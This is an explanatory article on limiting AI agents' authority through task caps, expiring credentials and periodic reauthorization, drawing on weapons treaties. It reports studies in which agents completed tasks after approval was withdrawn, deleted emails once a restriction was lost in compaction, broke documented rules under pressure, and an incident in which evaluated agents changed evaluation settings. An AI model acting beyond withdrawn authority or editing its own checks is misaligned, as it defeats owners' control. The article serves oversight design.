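# Time-Limited Authority for AI Agents: Task Caps, Expiring Credentials and Periodic Reauthorization

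## AI agents, their authority, and the time limits placed on weapons

Under time-limited authority, an AI agent's permission to act expires at a set point unless a person extends it. Agents can work on someone's behalf for hours or weeks with little supervision, and the limit is meant to have a person decide periodically whether the work should continue, so that one instruction does not stand indefinitely. Arms-control negotiators have pursued a similar aim for weapons that fire without a person choosing the target, and some of their rules are more than a century old.

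An agent is an AI system that uses tools such as code, web services and messages to act over many steps. A step is one action, usually a single tool call, such as opening a file, querying a database or sending an email. A chatbot without tools can draft an email to a supplier about a wrong invoice, but a person decides whether to send it. An agent with access to the company's mailbox and ledger can send the email, read the reply, correct the ledger entry and go on to the next invoice before anyone has checked its work.

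Suppose a finance manager tells an agent on Monday to keep the company's supplier accounts in order. The agent matches each emailed invoice to a purchase order, enters it in the ledger, writes to the supplier if the amounts differ, and schedules payment for the due date. The instruction sets no end point, so the manager could have meant the weekend's backlog or every invoice from then on. A human bookkeeper would probably ask which was meant by Friday, if only because they would see the manager in the office. An agent can continue for as long as the company pays for the computing.

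### Permission and proof of permission

An agent's authority is what a person or organisation has permitted it to do on their behalf. The finance manager's authority comes from the company. If the company allows the manager to approve payments of up to £5,000, the manager cannot pass on more than that. Authority has a scope (these accounts, this kind of payment, up to this sum) and a duration. Monday's instruction sets some of the scope and leaves the duration open. Authority also differs from ability. If the agent's mailbox access extends to the managing director's letters, it can read them, although nobody has permitted it to.

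The bank takes no part in the conversation between the manager and the agent. When a payment request arrives, the bank's system checks for a credential. This is the digital proof, such as a token or key, that makes a service accept the agent's requests. A credential is separate from the permission behind it, much as a door card is separate from a job. A former employee's card may still open the door after they have lost the right to enter, and a new employee may have the right to enter before their card arrives.

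Both mismatches can occur in the supplier accounts. Suppose that on Wednesday the manager, in a dispute with a haulage firm, tells the agent to pay that firm nothing more. The agent no longer has authority to pay the firm, but its payment credential still works, so the bank will carry out any payment the agent sends by mistake. If instead the credential expires at midnight on Thursday, the bank will refuse Friday's payments even though the manager still wants them made. Authority and credentials can also differ in scope, since a key to the ledger may open all of it, including payroll.

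A credential or permission can end through revocation, when someone withdraws it early, or through expiry, when it lapses without anyone acting. Expiry is appealing mainly because revocation depends on someone noticing a problem and knowing which credential to withdraw.

### Three ways for authority to run out

A task cap limits the time, steps, uses or money in one run of an agent, and the agent must stop when it reaches the limit. An expiring credential has a built-in end, after which services refuse requests that carry it. In reauthorization, a person decides again whether the agent may continue.

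The finance department could use all three limits together. It might cap each run at 300 steps or £20,000 in payments, issue a payment token that expires at six every evening, and have the manager decide on the first Monday of each month whether to continue the arrangement. The program that runs the agent would count the steps and halt it at the cap, and the bank's system would reject an expired token. Only reauthorization requires human judgement, because the manager has to read something and give an answer. A cap or an expired token gives a person a chance to reconsider, but that chance may go unused, because a scheduler may start a new run a minute later and other software may replace the token without any human decision.

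### Time limits on weapons

Autonomous weapons pose a more severe version of the same problem. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines them in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) as weapons that, once a person has switched them on, select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. They strike when their sensors detect heat, a shape, a speed or a radar signature that fits a general target profile. The user has therefore approved a kind of target but not the specific one, much as the finance manager approved the upkeep of the accounts but never saw a particular invoice. Such weapons don't need AI. The ICRC includes mines, some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears, and the close-in guns that defend ships against missiles.

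The likeness is one of structure only, and none of the weapons rules governs an agent that pays invoices.

The earliest legal time limits on weapons applied to mines. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 forbids states to lay unanchored contact mines at sea unless the mines become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Controls on land mines came later. The ICRC describes mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. It observes that armed forces used them far less restrictively than other autonomous weapons, and that the unacceptable humanitarian consequences led governments to write treaties specifically on mines.

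One of those treaties, Amended Protocol II of 1996 to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), sets time limits for remotely delivered mines, which artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. For the anti-personnel type, no more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, such as a battery that runs flat, and the two mechanisms together must leave no more than one mine in a thousand working after 120 days. The negotiators expected the first mechanism to fail sometimes and set the limits accordingly. A company that caps its agent's runs and also lets its tokens expire is similarly providing a second limit in case the first fails.

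For other remotely delivered mines, such as those against vehicles, the protocol sets no number of days. States must, so far as feasible, fit them with mechanisms that disable the mine once it no longer serves the military purpose for which they laid it. This limit fits the task more closely than a fixed period, but an inspector cannot check it against a calendar. Many governments later decided that a time limit on anti-personnel mines was not enough. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans these mines for its members, including self-destructing ones, so the 30-day and 120-day limits matter chiefly for states outside it, among them the United States, Russia and China.

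A time-limited mine deactivates when its period runs out, without any human decision. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) instead ties the time limit to a human decision. It requires a weapon to complete an engagement, meaning its attack on a target, within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". Under the same rule, an agent handling the supplier accounts would finish the month's invoices by the date the manager intended, or else stop or ask the manager and wait for an answer.

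Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that the clause originally limited only duration, and that the department added geography and other constraints in the 2023 revision. The revision also softened the standard of proof, so testing now has to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will behave as the clause requires, rather than "ensure" that it does.

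The clause is less strict than it may sound, because it sets no limit in minutes or hours. The timeframe is whatever the commander and operator intend, which may be long. As a rule about design and testing, the clause requires the department to build weapons that can keep to a deadline, but it does not require commanders to choose a short one.

Elsewhere, the directive requires renewed approval after certain changes rather than after a set time. Outside a few exempt classes, such as supervised defences against incoming attacks, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. They must review it again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures come to differ substantially from what they approved. The finance department could copy this by requiring a new decision whenever it replaces the model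 behind the agent or connects another bank account. The directive itself would not require this. It excludes mines, cyberspace capabilities and every system that is not a weapon, so it would not cover even an agent that kept the supplier accounts of an American air base.

*National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which President Trump signed in June 2026, gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the head of the department, 90 days to update the 2023 directive and required a review every year. The 2023 text was still the latest public version in late September 2026, according to 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a dispatch for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that relays the Washington Post. The directive can remain valid for up to ten years, as could its 2012 predecessor, according to Human Rights Watch (2023).

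### The Red Cross recommendation and the Geneva talks

The ICRC has urged governments since 2015 to agree international limits on autonomous weapons, and it recommends new, legally binding rules. In its 2021 position, it proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently predict. For the rest, it recommended limits on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use, so that a person can exercise judgement and control over a specific attack. Its reasoning is that people can assess only the circumstances they can foresee. The recommendations also cover the types of target, the presence of civilians, human supervision and the means to deactivate the weapon in time. These measures are needed alongside a time limit because a loitering munition with a ten-minute life can still do great harm over a market square.

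Armed forces currently rely more on supervision than on time limits to control autonomous weapons. In its 2025 paper, the ICRC reports that they generally use these weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, that many of the weapons stay fixed in place, and that a human operator watches almost all of them in real time and can intervene. It also warns that current military interest in swarms and in "offensive" systems such as loitering munitions could erode these restraints. Time limits matter more when nobody is watching, as is usual when an AI agent processes invoices overnight.

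Governments have discussed the same limits in Geneva, where a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) has met under the CCW. In 2023, the group stated that countries should limit the targets, duration and scope of such weapons, according to Digital Watch's online guide to the talks, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft of 18 December 2025, states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". One measure is to make sure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. States can do this by restricting the scale of the operation, including the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake autonomously. Limiting the number of engagements is similar to capping the number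 of steps an AI agent can take.

Two neighbouring clauses also bear on time limits. Under one, states should ensure they can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" build in a mechanism by which it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself. Deactivation by the state corresponds to revocation and the built-in mechanism to expiry, and the "and/or" would let a government rely on revocation alone. Under the other, the weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. A deadline is presumably such a parameter, so the weapon could not extend its own.

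All this was provisional, because the delegations recorded their agreement on the condition that nothing was agreed until everything was. The measures on human control are worded as things that states "should" do.

UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, lists a further draft of 5 June 2026 and a final report, which the group adopted in early September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that delegations made late cuts to the text, removing references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes, it reports. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a summary of the Washington Post report by the Indian news agency IANS, lists a requirement for human review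 of AI-selected targets among the deletions.

Neither account of the cuts mentions duration. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparatory meeting the following week, the group's chair said that the report still contained a requirement of human judgement and control, with measures for putting it into practice. This is weak evidence that the duration clause survived, but it does not establish that the December wording did. The December draft did not contain the references to predictability and reliability, so delegations had added to the text before they cut it.

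On 21 November 2026 the CCW's review conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons, but did not settle whether it will be legally binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account sympathetic to a treaty, reports that Russia had refused the word "negotiate" and a mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", and that the United States had also worked to weaken the text. Both countries consider existing law sufficient, bdnews24 (2026) reported in March. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules.

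Russia's delegation told the September meeting that each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control. Under that approach, a government could set any time limit it liked for its weapons, or none. The treaty provisions that set a numerical limit on a weapon's working life are still the old ones on mines.

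## Why an approval loses its force over time

The mine treaties limit a weapon's working life in days, and the ICRC wants governments to limit how long other autonomous weapons operate. In both cases a person gives approval at one moment and the effects come later, when the facts may have changed. Applied to AI agents, the argument for time limits has four premises:

1. Consent rests on an assessment that a person makes when giving it.
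2. Afterwards the world, the person's wishes or the agent's own state changes.
3. The person cannot foresee or notice every change.
4. A fresh look restores the match between what the person approved and what the agent is doing.

Consent should lapse unless a person renews it. Suppose a finance manager approved an agent's work on supplier accounts in March, after reviewing the suppliers, the budget and the model that ran the agent. By September, one supplier has new owners, the budget is smaller and the IT department has replaced the model. The March decision may have been sensible, but nobody has assessed the current arrangement.

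### When an attack begins

A soldier who fires a rifle chooses the target and attacks it in a single act. With an autonomous weapon, the strike may come hours after the person's last act, and lawyers disagree about when the attack begins. Some say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. The ICRC argues that it begins at activation, because the laws of war require people to make the legal assessments, and they can make them only before activation. If the attack began at detection, the duty to assess it would arise when no person was involved. The ICRC also cites Amended Protocol II, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment a soldier lays a mine.

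The user must therefore judge every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, and allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict constraints that limit the number of potential outcomes. Suppose a commander activates a weapon for ten minutes against military lorries on a stretch of road. The commander has to consider the vehicles now on or near the road. If the weapon runs for six hours instead, the commander also has to consider buses, refugees in borrowed trucks and a possible ceasefire.

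An approval can cover a longer period if the facts behind it change slowly. In war, for example, a civilian vehicle that soldiers have requisitioned to reach the front is a lawful target only during that use, whereas a tank or a warship is military by nature. The ICRC therefore recommends restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, whose legal status will probably stay the same between activation and strike.

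*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gave an earlier version of this account. It also treats activation as the start of the attack, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is "directly endangered", a phrase from a 1982 survey of military lawyers about mines. It says a lawful attack depends on the "continuing validity" of the user's assumptions about the target and its surroundings. For example, a house stops being a military objective once the soldiers in it leave, and civilians may walk up to a target after activation. The report concludes that longer operation generally makes the results less predictable, because the surroundings change.

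On this account, a time limit helps even if nobody looks at the weapon again, because the user doesn't have to predict as far ahead. Renewal also lets the user decide using newer facts. An agent that stops after an hour and asks to continue therefore offers both benefits if the person who answers looks at the facts, while one that stops for good offers only the first.

### Approving a rule instead of a situation

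People often consent to things they have not assessed in detail. A householder who sets up a direct debit for electricity agrees to pay bills before knowing their size. The finance manager might tell the agent to pay any invoice that matches a signed purchase order, whatever the amount. If a supplier raises its prices, the agent still acts within the manager's consent. Someone who approves a rule seems to have allowed for change already, so it is not obvious why that consent should lapse.

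People allow only for the changes they can imagine. The householder expected higher bills in winter but probably did not consider a £9,000 bill from a faulty meter. Even so, the objection is partly right. Consent to a well-drawn rule lasts longer than consent to one set of facts, just as permission to attack tanks remains sound for longer than permission to attack requisitioned lorries. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a computer-security paper on agents that act on old approvals, similarly accepts a standing "Allow Always" approval, provided that its recorded scope covers the full details of each operation the agent requests.

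### Approvals that go stale before they expire

The chance that a fact behind an approval has changed grows with time. Suppose a hypothetical approval depends on ten facts, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of changing in any week. The chance that at least one has changed is about 10 per cent after a week, 40 per cent after five weeks and more than 99 per cent after a year. A long approval therefore deserves more suspicion than a short one, even if no single change is likely.

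Elapsed time is only a rough guide to whether an approval is stale, however, because it is events that make it stale. An approval can be out of date a minute after a person gives it, months before it expires, or still be sound on the day it lapses. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, list six classes of change that can make an approval stale. They include a new model or revised instructions, a new tool or credential, a new agent to which the first has delegated work, and outside content, such as an email, that the agent stores and later treats as an instruction.

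The most awkward kind of change for a security team is one where the agent stays the same but its actions begin to have much larger consequences. For example, a coding agent may move from testing a program on a private machine to publishing it under the same approval. Zhang and Zhang propose that each approval should list the changes after which it remains valid and set a limit on the agent's effects that only a new approval from the user can raise. A monitor outside the agent's control would suspend the approval after any change not listed, even if the approval had not yet expired. Under this proposal, most changes would not need a new decision from a person.

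*Lingering Authority* (2026) follows the same principle on a smaller scale. In its worked example, a coding agent needs a second file for one part of its task. The system grants access for that part and revokes it when the part ends, regardless of how much time has passed.

Santos-Grueiro measured what agents do when an approval stops being valid partway through a task. Agents running on five models carried out 18 tasks that involved lasting changes to records on local services. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the agent's first preparation or write, the owner withdrew the approval or altered a fact it depended on. Some agents received no signal, some received a notice, and some had a tool for checking the status. The table gives the runs in which the agent completed the task without authority.

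| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Fable | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Sonnet | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests. The "no signal" column overstates the agents' fault, since in many runs the agent had no way to discover the change. But in 14 of the 36 runs the agent's ordinary tools could have revealed it, and each of the four models with complete data still went ahead in 8 to 13 of those. Most of Qwen's failures after a notice came from runs where it had sent the write before the notice could arrive.

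These results favour notices over deadlines. The approval stopped being valid between two steps of one task, so a daily or hourly expiry would not have helped, while a plain message stopped three of the models almost every time. But a notice depends on somebody knowing about the change and having a way to report it, and often there is no such way. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found mechanisms for granting and checking permission but almost none for withdrawing it dynamically or letting it age out. A deadline is useful as a backstop for events that nobody listed or reported.

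### Whether agents drift from their instructions

The agent's own behaviour may also change during a long run, even if its model and instructions stay the same. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this in a simulated investment fund. They told an agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, then sent it news and emails that favoured the opposite aim without ordering a change. They ran each test for 30 simulated quarters, with 20 random seeds. Their drift score measured how far the share of money invested according to the goal fell below its level in a run without such pressure, so a fall from 80 to 60 per cent scored 0.2.

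With a plain statement of the goal, the profit-seeking agents scored between 0.51 and 0.93 and the emissions-cutting agents between 0.25 and 0.37. A more emphatic instruction reduced drift in every model. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens of text. (These tokens are word fragments, unrelated to the access tokens that serve as credentials.)

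Much of that drift had disappeared within a year. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and ten seeds, and every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. But when the newer models took over a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across all settings. A company that upgrades its agent's model partway through a task may therefore pass on the old model's errors with the history of the run.

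Results for coding agents were more mixed. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 programming tasks in random order, with ten runs per condition. In one condition, the instructions favoured speed and told the agent to skip a repeated security check, while comments in the code argued for the check. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first but had broken it in every run by the ninth task. Haiku 4.5 kept to it, and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it in one run out of ten. GPT-5 mini had drifted towards the safer practice, but this was still a departure from what its user approved. Across the whole study, pressure from the comments had a more consistent effect than the number of tasks completed.

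Two studies of agents in less adversarial settings also give only qualified support to the idea of steady decay. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited a chat agent that guided people through reflection exercises. The agent met the length limit in 82 per cent of early replies, against 62 per cent after the fifteenth turn. The worst stretch came in an exercise that asked for unusually detailed plans, so the task may explain part of the fall. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that arranged care for simulated patients. Among runs that reached all the required outcomes, the first breach of a permission rule came at a median of 42 per cent of the way through, and in 35 per cent of these runs it came in the first third. Runs with a breach were longer, at 80 steps against 56, but the gap shrank to 6 steps when the researchers compared runs of the same model on the same case, so harder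 cases probably account for much of the difference. A time limit late in the run would have come after most of the first breaches.

The clearest evidence that instructions can weaken during a run concerns context compaction, in which software replaces the history of a long run with a summary as it nears the limit of how much text the model can take in at once. The summary may preserve the task but omit the restrictions on it. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". They ran 100 sessions, compacted each one after about 100,000 tokens, and then sent a message such as "continue". The agent never deleted emails without approval before compaction, but it did in 30 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the restriction.

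In wider tests by Wang and colleagues, the summarising methods kept only 17 per cent of such restrictions on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found a similar problem in four more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on long research and programming tasks. Of three rules the agents had to follow, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

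Drift therefore occurs in some conditions, but it depends more on pressure, inherited errors and lost text than on elapsed time. An agent that handles three emails a week may run for months before its first compaction, while a busy one may reach it in an afternoon. Drift can also be reduced without involving a person. When Wang and colleagues stored the restrictions separately and added them back after each summary, more than 90 per cent survived. Starting a new run with the original instructions should have a similar effect. The drift experiments support limiting the length of a run more than they support asking the manager to renew consent every month.

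### Watching continuously instead of looking again

If software can detect a change as soon as it happens, a scheduled review looks redundant. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues for deciding at each tool call whether the agent has authority, instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes one method, in which the system numbers each version of an agent's authority and of the facts behind it. Every approval carries the numbers current when it was issued, and the checkpoint in front of a service refuses an approval whose numbers are out of date.

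Such checks can work very well on the conditions they cover. In one of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, agents had to fix software bugs and then publish the result, but the owner had silently withdrawn permission to publish. Without a check just before publication, three of the models published in all 12 runs. With the check, none of the 12 went through, and in 11 of them the agent published instead to a test site it had separate permission to use.

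But somebody has to write the conditions down, and Santos-Grueiro's guarantee doesn't cover any fact that the policy omits. It won't protect a finance department that forgets to list "the supplier is not under investigation." Listing too much, on the other hand, can block legitimate work, as happened when one policy tied approval to a whole record and a field that the agent had never read changed. A monitor also can't detect that the manager has lost confidence in a supplier unless the manager records it. A person who reviews the approval again can notice something that nobody thought to list, which is the main reason to keep scheduled reviews alongside continuous checks.

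### What a fresh look restores

A manager who clicks "continue" without reading puts a recent date on an old assessment without restoring the approval's force. People approve carelessly when prompts are frequent. This severely limits the argument, because its last premise holds only when someone reviewing the agent compares its current work with what they want.

There is some evidence that attention from a person changes what agents do. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) tested agents on three computer-operations tasks that they could not complete without breaking a documented rule. Adding software and instructions that pushed the agents to persist raised the rate of violations from 38.9 to 68.8 per cent across three open-weight models, and from zero to 27.1 per cent in a commercial one. Violations fell when a simulated user engaged with the agent and asked questions. Telling the agent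 to document its own conduct also helped, but less overall.

A reminder alone has a weaker effect. In the email experiment, repeating the restriction in the first message after compaction cut the share of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13 per cent, which is still a high rate of unwanted deletion. Software could have sent that reminder, so the result does not show that a person's judgement adds anything.

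Requiring an owner to renew an agent's approval is useful even if the owner reviews it carelessly, because an agent whose owner has lost interest, changed jobs or died will eventually stop. Automatic renewal removes this benefit, since software will keep renewing the approval in the owner's absence.

### Where the comparison with weapons fails

Time limits on approvals matter more for actions that can't be undone, such as a missile strike, than for reversible ones. An accountant can correct a ledger entry, and an administrator can restore a deleted file from a backup, so a stale approval for such work may take only an hour to put right. But office work also becomes irreversible once information or money leaves the organisation. In *BABA-Bench*, some agents submitted a release of medical records before confirming what the patient would let them share, and no later correction can make the recipient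 forget the contents.

Software also takes far less effort to supervise. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula under which operating uncrewed vehicles safely requires one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer, so a single vehicle with one payload needs three people. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, a complete request, including the check on its authority, typically took between 47 and 57 milliseconds. An army may have to shorten a weapon's active period because it cannot watch the weapon well enough, whereas a company can check every payment its agent requests, at least against the conditions it has written down.

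An agent can also ask a person before it continues. The US directive allows for weapons that obtain further input from an operator, but jamming or the speed of an attack may make that impossible. By contrast, an agent that finds an odd invoice can message the manager and wait until morning. If agents asked reliably, the case for scheduled renewal would be considerably weaker, but they don't yet. With a status tool available throughout, GPT checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12, Gemma in 6 and Qwen in none. The agents in *BABA-Bench* opened the guidance on when to obtain consent in 76 per cent of runs, but often broke the rule anyway.

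The deepest difference between weapons and commercial agents is legal. According to the ICRC, people must determine whether each attack is lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgement however capable the machine. The ICRC therefore emphasizes activation, the last point at which a person can make that judgement. Ordinary commerce rarely requires a person to judge each transaction separately, and a company may let software decide that an invoice is in order. The case for renewing a commercial agent's authority must therefore usually rest on practical benefits rather than a legal duty.

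### Three hard cases

An office manager asks an agent to watch a shared mailbox and flag any message from a regulator. A year later, the instructions are the same and the agent has made no known mistake. Applied strictly, the argument for expiry would have ended this permission many times for little gain, because the rule is narrow and its subject stable. But staff may now use the mailbox for sickness notes and complaints about colleagues, so the agent reads material the manager never meant to expose. The company may also have replaced the model. It makes sense to reconsider the permission when the agent's access or model changes, and to set a distant expiry date in case nobody reports such a change. Any restriction, such as "never delete", needs to be stored outside the agent's running summary, because the agent could lose it in the first busy week.

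An approval can become outdated before it expires. Suppose a manager approves a flight at £420 at ten o'clock, the approval lasts until eleven, and by ten past ten the fare is £610. Shortening the approval to five minutes would not solve the problem, since the fare could jump after three, or the approval could lapse while the fare was unchanged and the agent was still filling in the passenger's details. The manager should approve a condition, such as this flight at no more than £450, and the payment service should check the price when it takes the money. An expiry date still serves a smaller purpose, which is to stop the agent from buying the ticket next month, when the fare has dropped to £430 but the client has cancelled the meeting.

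In *AI Security*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, Kolhe (2026) imagines an auditor asking about an agent that read customer data on day 45. Its task had ended on day 10 and the employee who owned the agent had left the company on day 30, but its access token was valid for 90 days. Kolhe leads strategy for AI-agent products at Okta, which sells identity software, and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but the reasoning holds. The employee could pass on only the authority that the company had given them, and that authority ended on day 30 at the latest, 60 days before the token expired.

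Kolhe prefers to revoke the token automatically when the task finishes on day 10. That works if the system can tell that the task has finished, which is harder for open-ended work such as keeping accounts in order. Revoking it when the employee leaves would also work if the personnel department knows the agent exists. Suppose neither happens, but the agent needs its owner's renewed consent every 14 days and stops if there is no answer. A careless employee might approve it on day 14 and again on day 28 without reading anything. On day 42 nobody would be there to answer, and the agent would stop three days before it reached the customer data. If the company still needed the work, it would have to name a new owner, who would have to decide what the agent was for.

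## Task caps and what they should count

Fortnightly renewal would have stopped the ownerless agent on day 42, but it would not have limited how much work the agent did in each fortnight. A task cap, enforced by a program outside the agent, limits how much work the agent can do in a single run.

A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions is weaker than one enforced outside the agent. If the finance manager writes "stop after 300 steps", the agent has to keep count. It may miscount, lose the sentence when software compacts its history, or read an email that persuades it to carry on. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, object to such safeguards because they rely on the same reasoning that an attacker is trying to influence. Their system puts a gate between the agent and its tools. The gate checks each proposed call against a written policy and lets only approved calls through. A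 counter at such a gate works even if the agent has forgotten the limit. Telling the agent about the cap is still useful, because an agent that knows it has 300 steps left can deal with the urgent invoices first.

An agent that can edit its own limits is not bound by them. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the company's research infrastructure. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) links to OpenAI's report on the incident. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #195" (November 2026), the agents changed evaluation settings there.

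### Clock time and parallel agents

A limit on clock time addresses the risk that the facts behind an approval will change while the agent works. It also limits how long a mistake can continue unnoticed. But clock time is a poor measure of how much the agent does.

An agent that makes 20 tool calls a minute takes 1,200 steps in an hour. Fifty such agents working in parallel can take 60,000 steps without any of them exceeding a one-hour cap. The table shows how the total depends on what the cap counts and whether the agents share it.

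| Cap | One agent | Fifty agents in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| One hour for each agent | 1,200 steps | 60,000 steps |
| 1,200 steps for each agent | 1,200 steps in an hour | 60,000 steps in an hour |
| 1,200 steps shared by all | 1,200 steps in an hour | 1,200 steps in 72 seconds |

The shared cap keeps the total the same, but it might stop all fifty agents before any had finished an invoice. The company would probably raise the cap, but someone would then have to decide that 60,000 steps were acceptable.

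One agent may also delegate work to others, so the number of agents can grow without the manager's involvement. In *AGENTCAP*, a delegated permission cannot allow more calls or last longer than the permission it came from. This rule checks each delegated permission separately, so it does not by itself limit the total number of calls. An agent with a budget of ten calls could give ten to each of five others, 50 in all, without breaking the rule. A shared cap needs a single counter that every agent draws from.

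A fixed time cap also allows more work as models get faster. OpenAI reports that in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, its GPT-6 Astra model took about 40 minutes per task, against about 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored higher. A one-hour cap would interrupt an average task on the older model but leave the newer one 20 minutes to start something else. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the same reason for treating running time as an imperfect proxy for autonomy.

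Elapsed time can also overstate an agent's activity. An agent that waits three hours for a supplier's reply uses three hours of its cap without doing anything.

### Steps, uses and money

A step cap limits how many chances an agent has to do damage, however fast it works. It is particularly good at catching an agent stuck in a loop, such as one retrying the same failed login 500 times. Its weakness is that it weights every step equally. Surapani and colleagues define a tool invocation broadly enough to cover both a low-risk read and a high-consequence write, so opening an invoice and paying it would each count once.

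Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and estimated that 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, 1,200 steps would include about ten irreversible actions, and 60,000 would include about 480. The estimate is rough, because Claude classified the calls and could not always distinguish real actions from simulated ones. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where most mistakes are easy to undo. An agent that emails suppliers all day would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

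One step can also contain a lot of work. If the agent writes a script that changes 10,000 ledger entries and runs it with one tool call, the counter goes up by one. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to evade the cap, because a script is an efficient way to do the job.

Counting the uses of one permission avoids some of this by limiting the count to the actions that matter most. In a sample banking policy, Suresh and Gao give an agent permission to send money that lasts 30 seconds and covers one transfer. The agent must already hold permission to check the balance. Under this policy, the agent could read invoices freely but would need a new permission for every payment. However, the gate issues these permissions automatically and the sample rule sets no daily limit, so a company that wanted at most 40 payments a day would have to count them separately.

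A limit on uses also doesn't restrict the amount of a transfer or who receives it, so an agent allowed one payment could send £40,000 to a thief instead of £40 to a supplier. Suresh and Gao point out that expiry and rate limits cannot distinguish a legitimate call from one that an attacker has prompted within the same limits. Their gate therefore also checks where the recipient's details came from, and refuses the transfer if they appear only in untrusted material, such as a document the agent has read. With this system in place, agents running on GPT-5.4 carried out none of the attackers' actions in two standard sets of tests. Because the tests covered the whole system, they don't show how much the 30-second limit contributed.

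*AGENTCAP* also has a kind of cap on suspicious behaviour. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and every refused or abnormal call multiplies the score by 0.7. Three in a row reduce it to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. Under the default settings, the agent loses permission to write after the second and all its permissions after the third. Each normal outcome closes 1 per cent of the gap between the score and 1, so it takes 79 normal outcomes to raise the score from 0.56 to 0.8. An agent making 20 ordinary calls a minute would recover in about four minutes. The method is therefore much better at catching a burst of bad calls than one bad call every ten minutes.

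A cap on money can limit either what the agent costs to run or what it pays out. A cap on running costs handles parallel agents well if they all draw on one account, since fifty agents use up the budget about fifty times as fast as one. But cost is only loosely related to harm. Deleting a folder of contracts may cost a fraction of a penny, while a harmless 40-page report may cost several pounds. The cap also loosens as prices fall, since a £10 budget buys 500 steps at 2p each but 1,000 at 1p.

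A payment cap, such as the finance department's £20,000 limit, restricts direct losses but doesn't prevent harm that involves no payment, such as an agent sending the payroll file to a supplier.

### Time since a person last looked

All these counts normally reset to zero when a new run begins, so if a scheduler restarts the agent every hour, a 1,200-step cap allows 28,800 steps a day indefinitely. The time since a person last reviewed the work carries over between runs, and only another review resets it. It measures how old the approval is and how long an error could have gone unseen.

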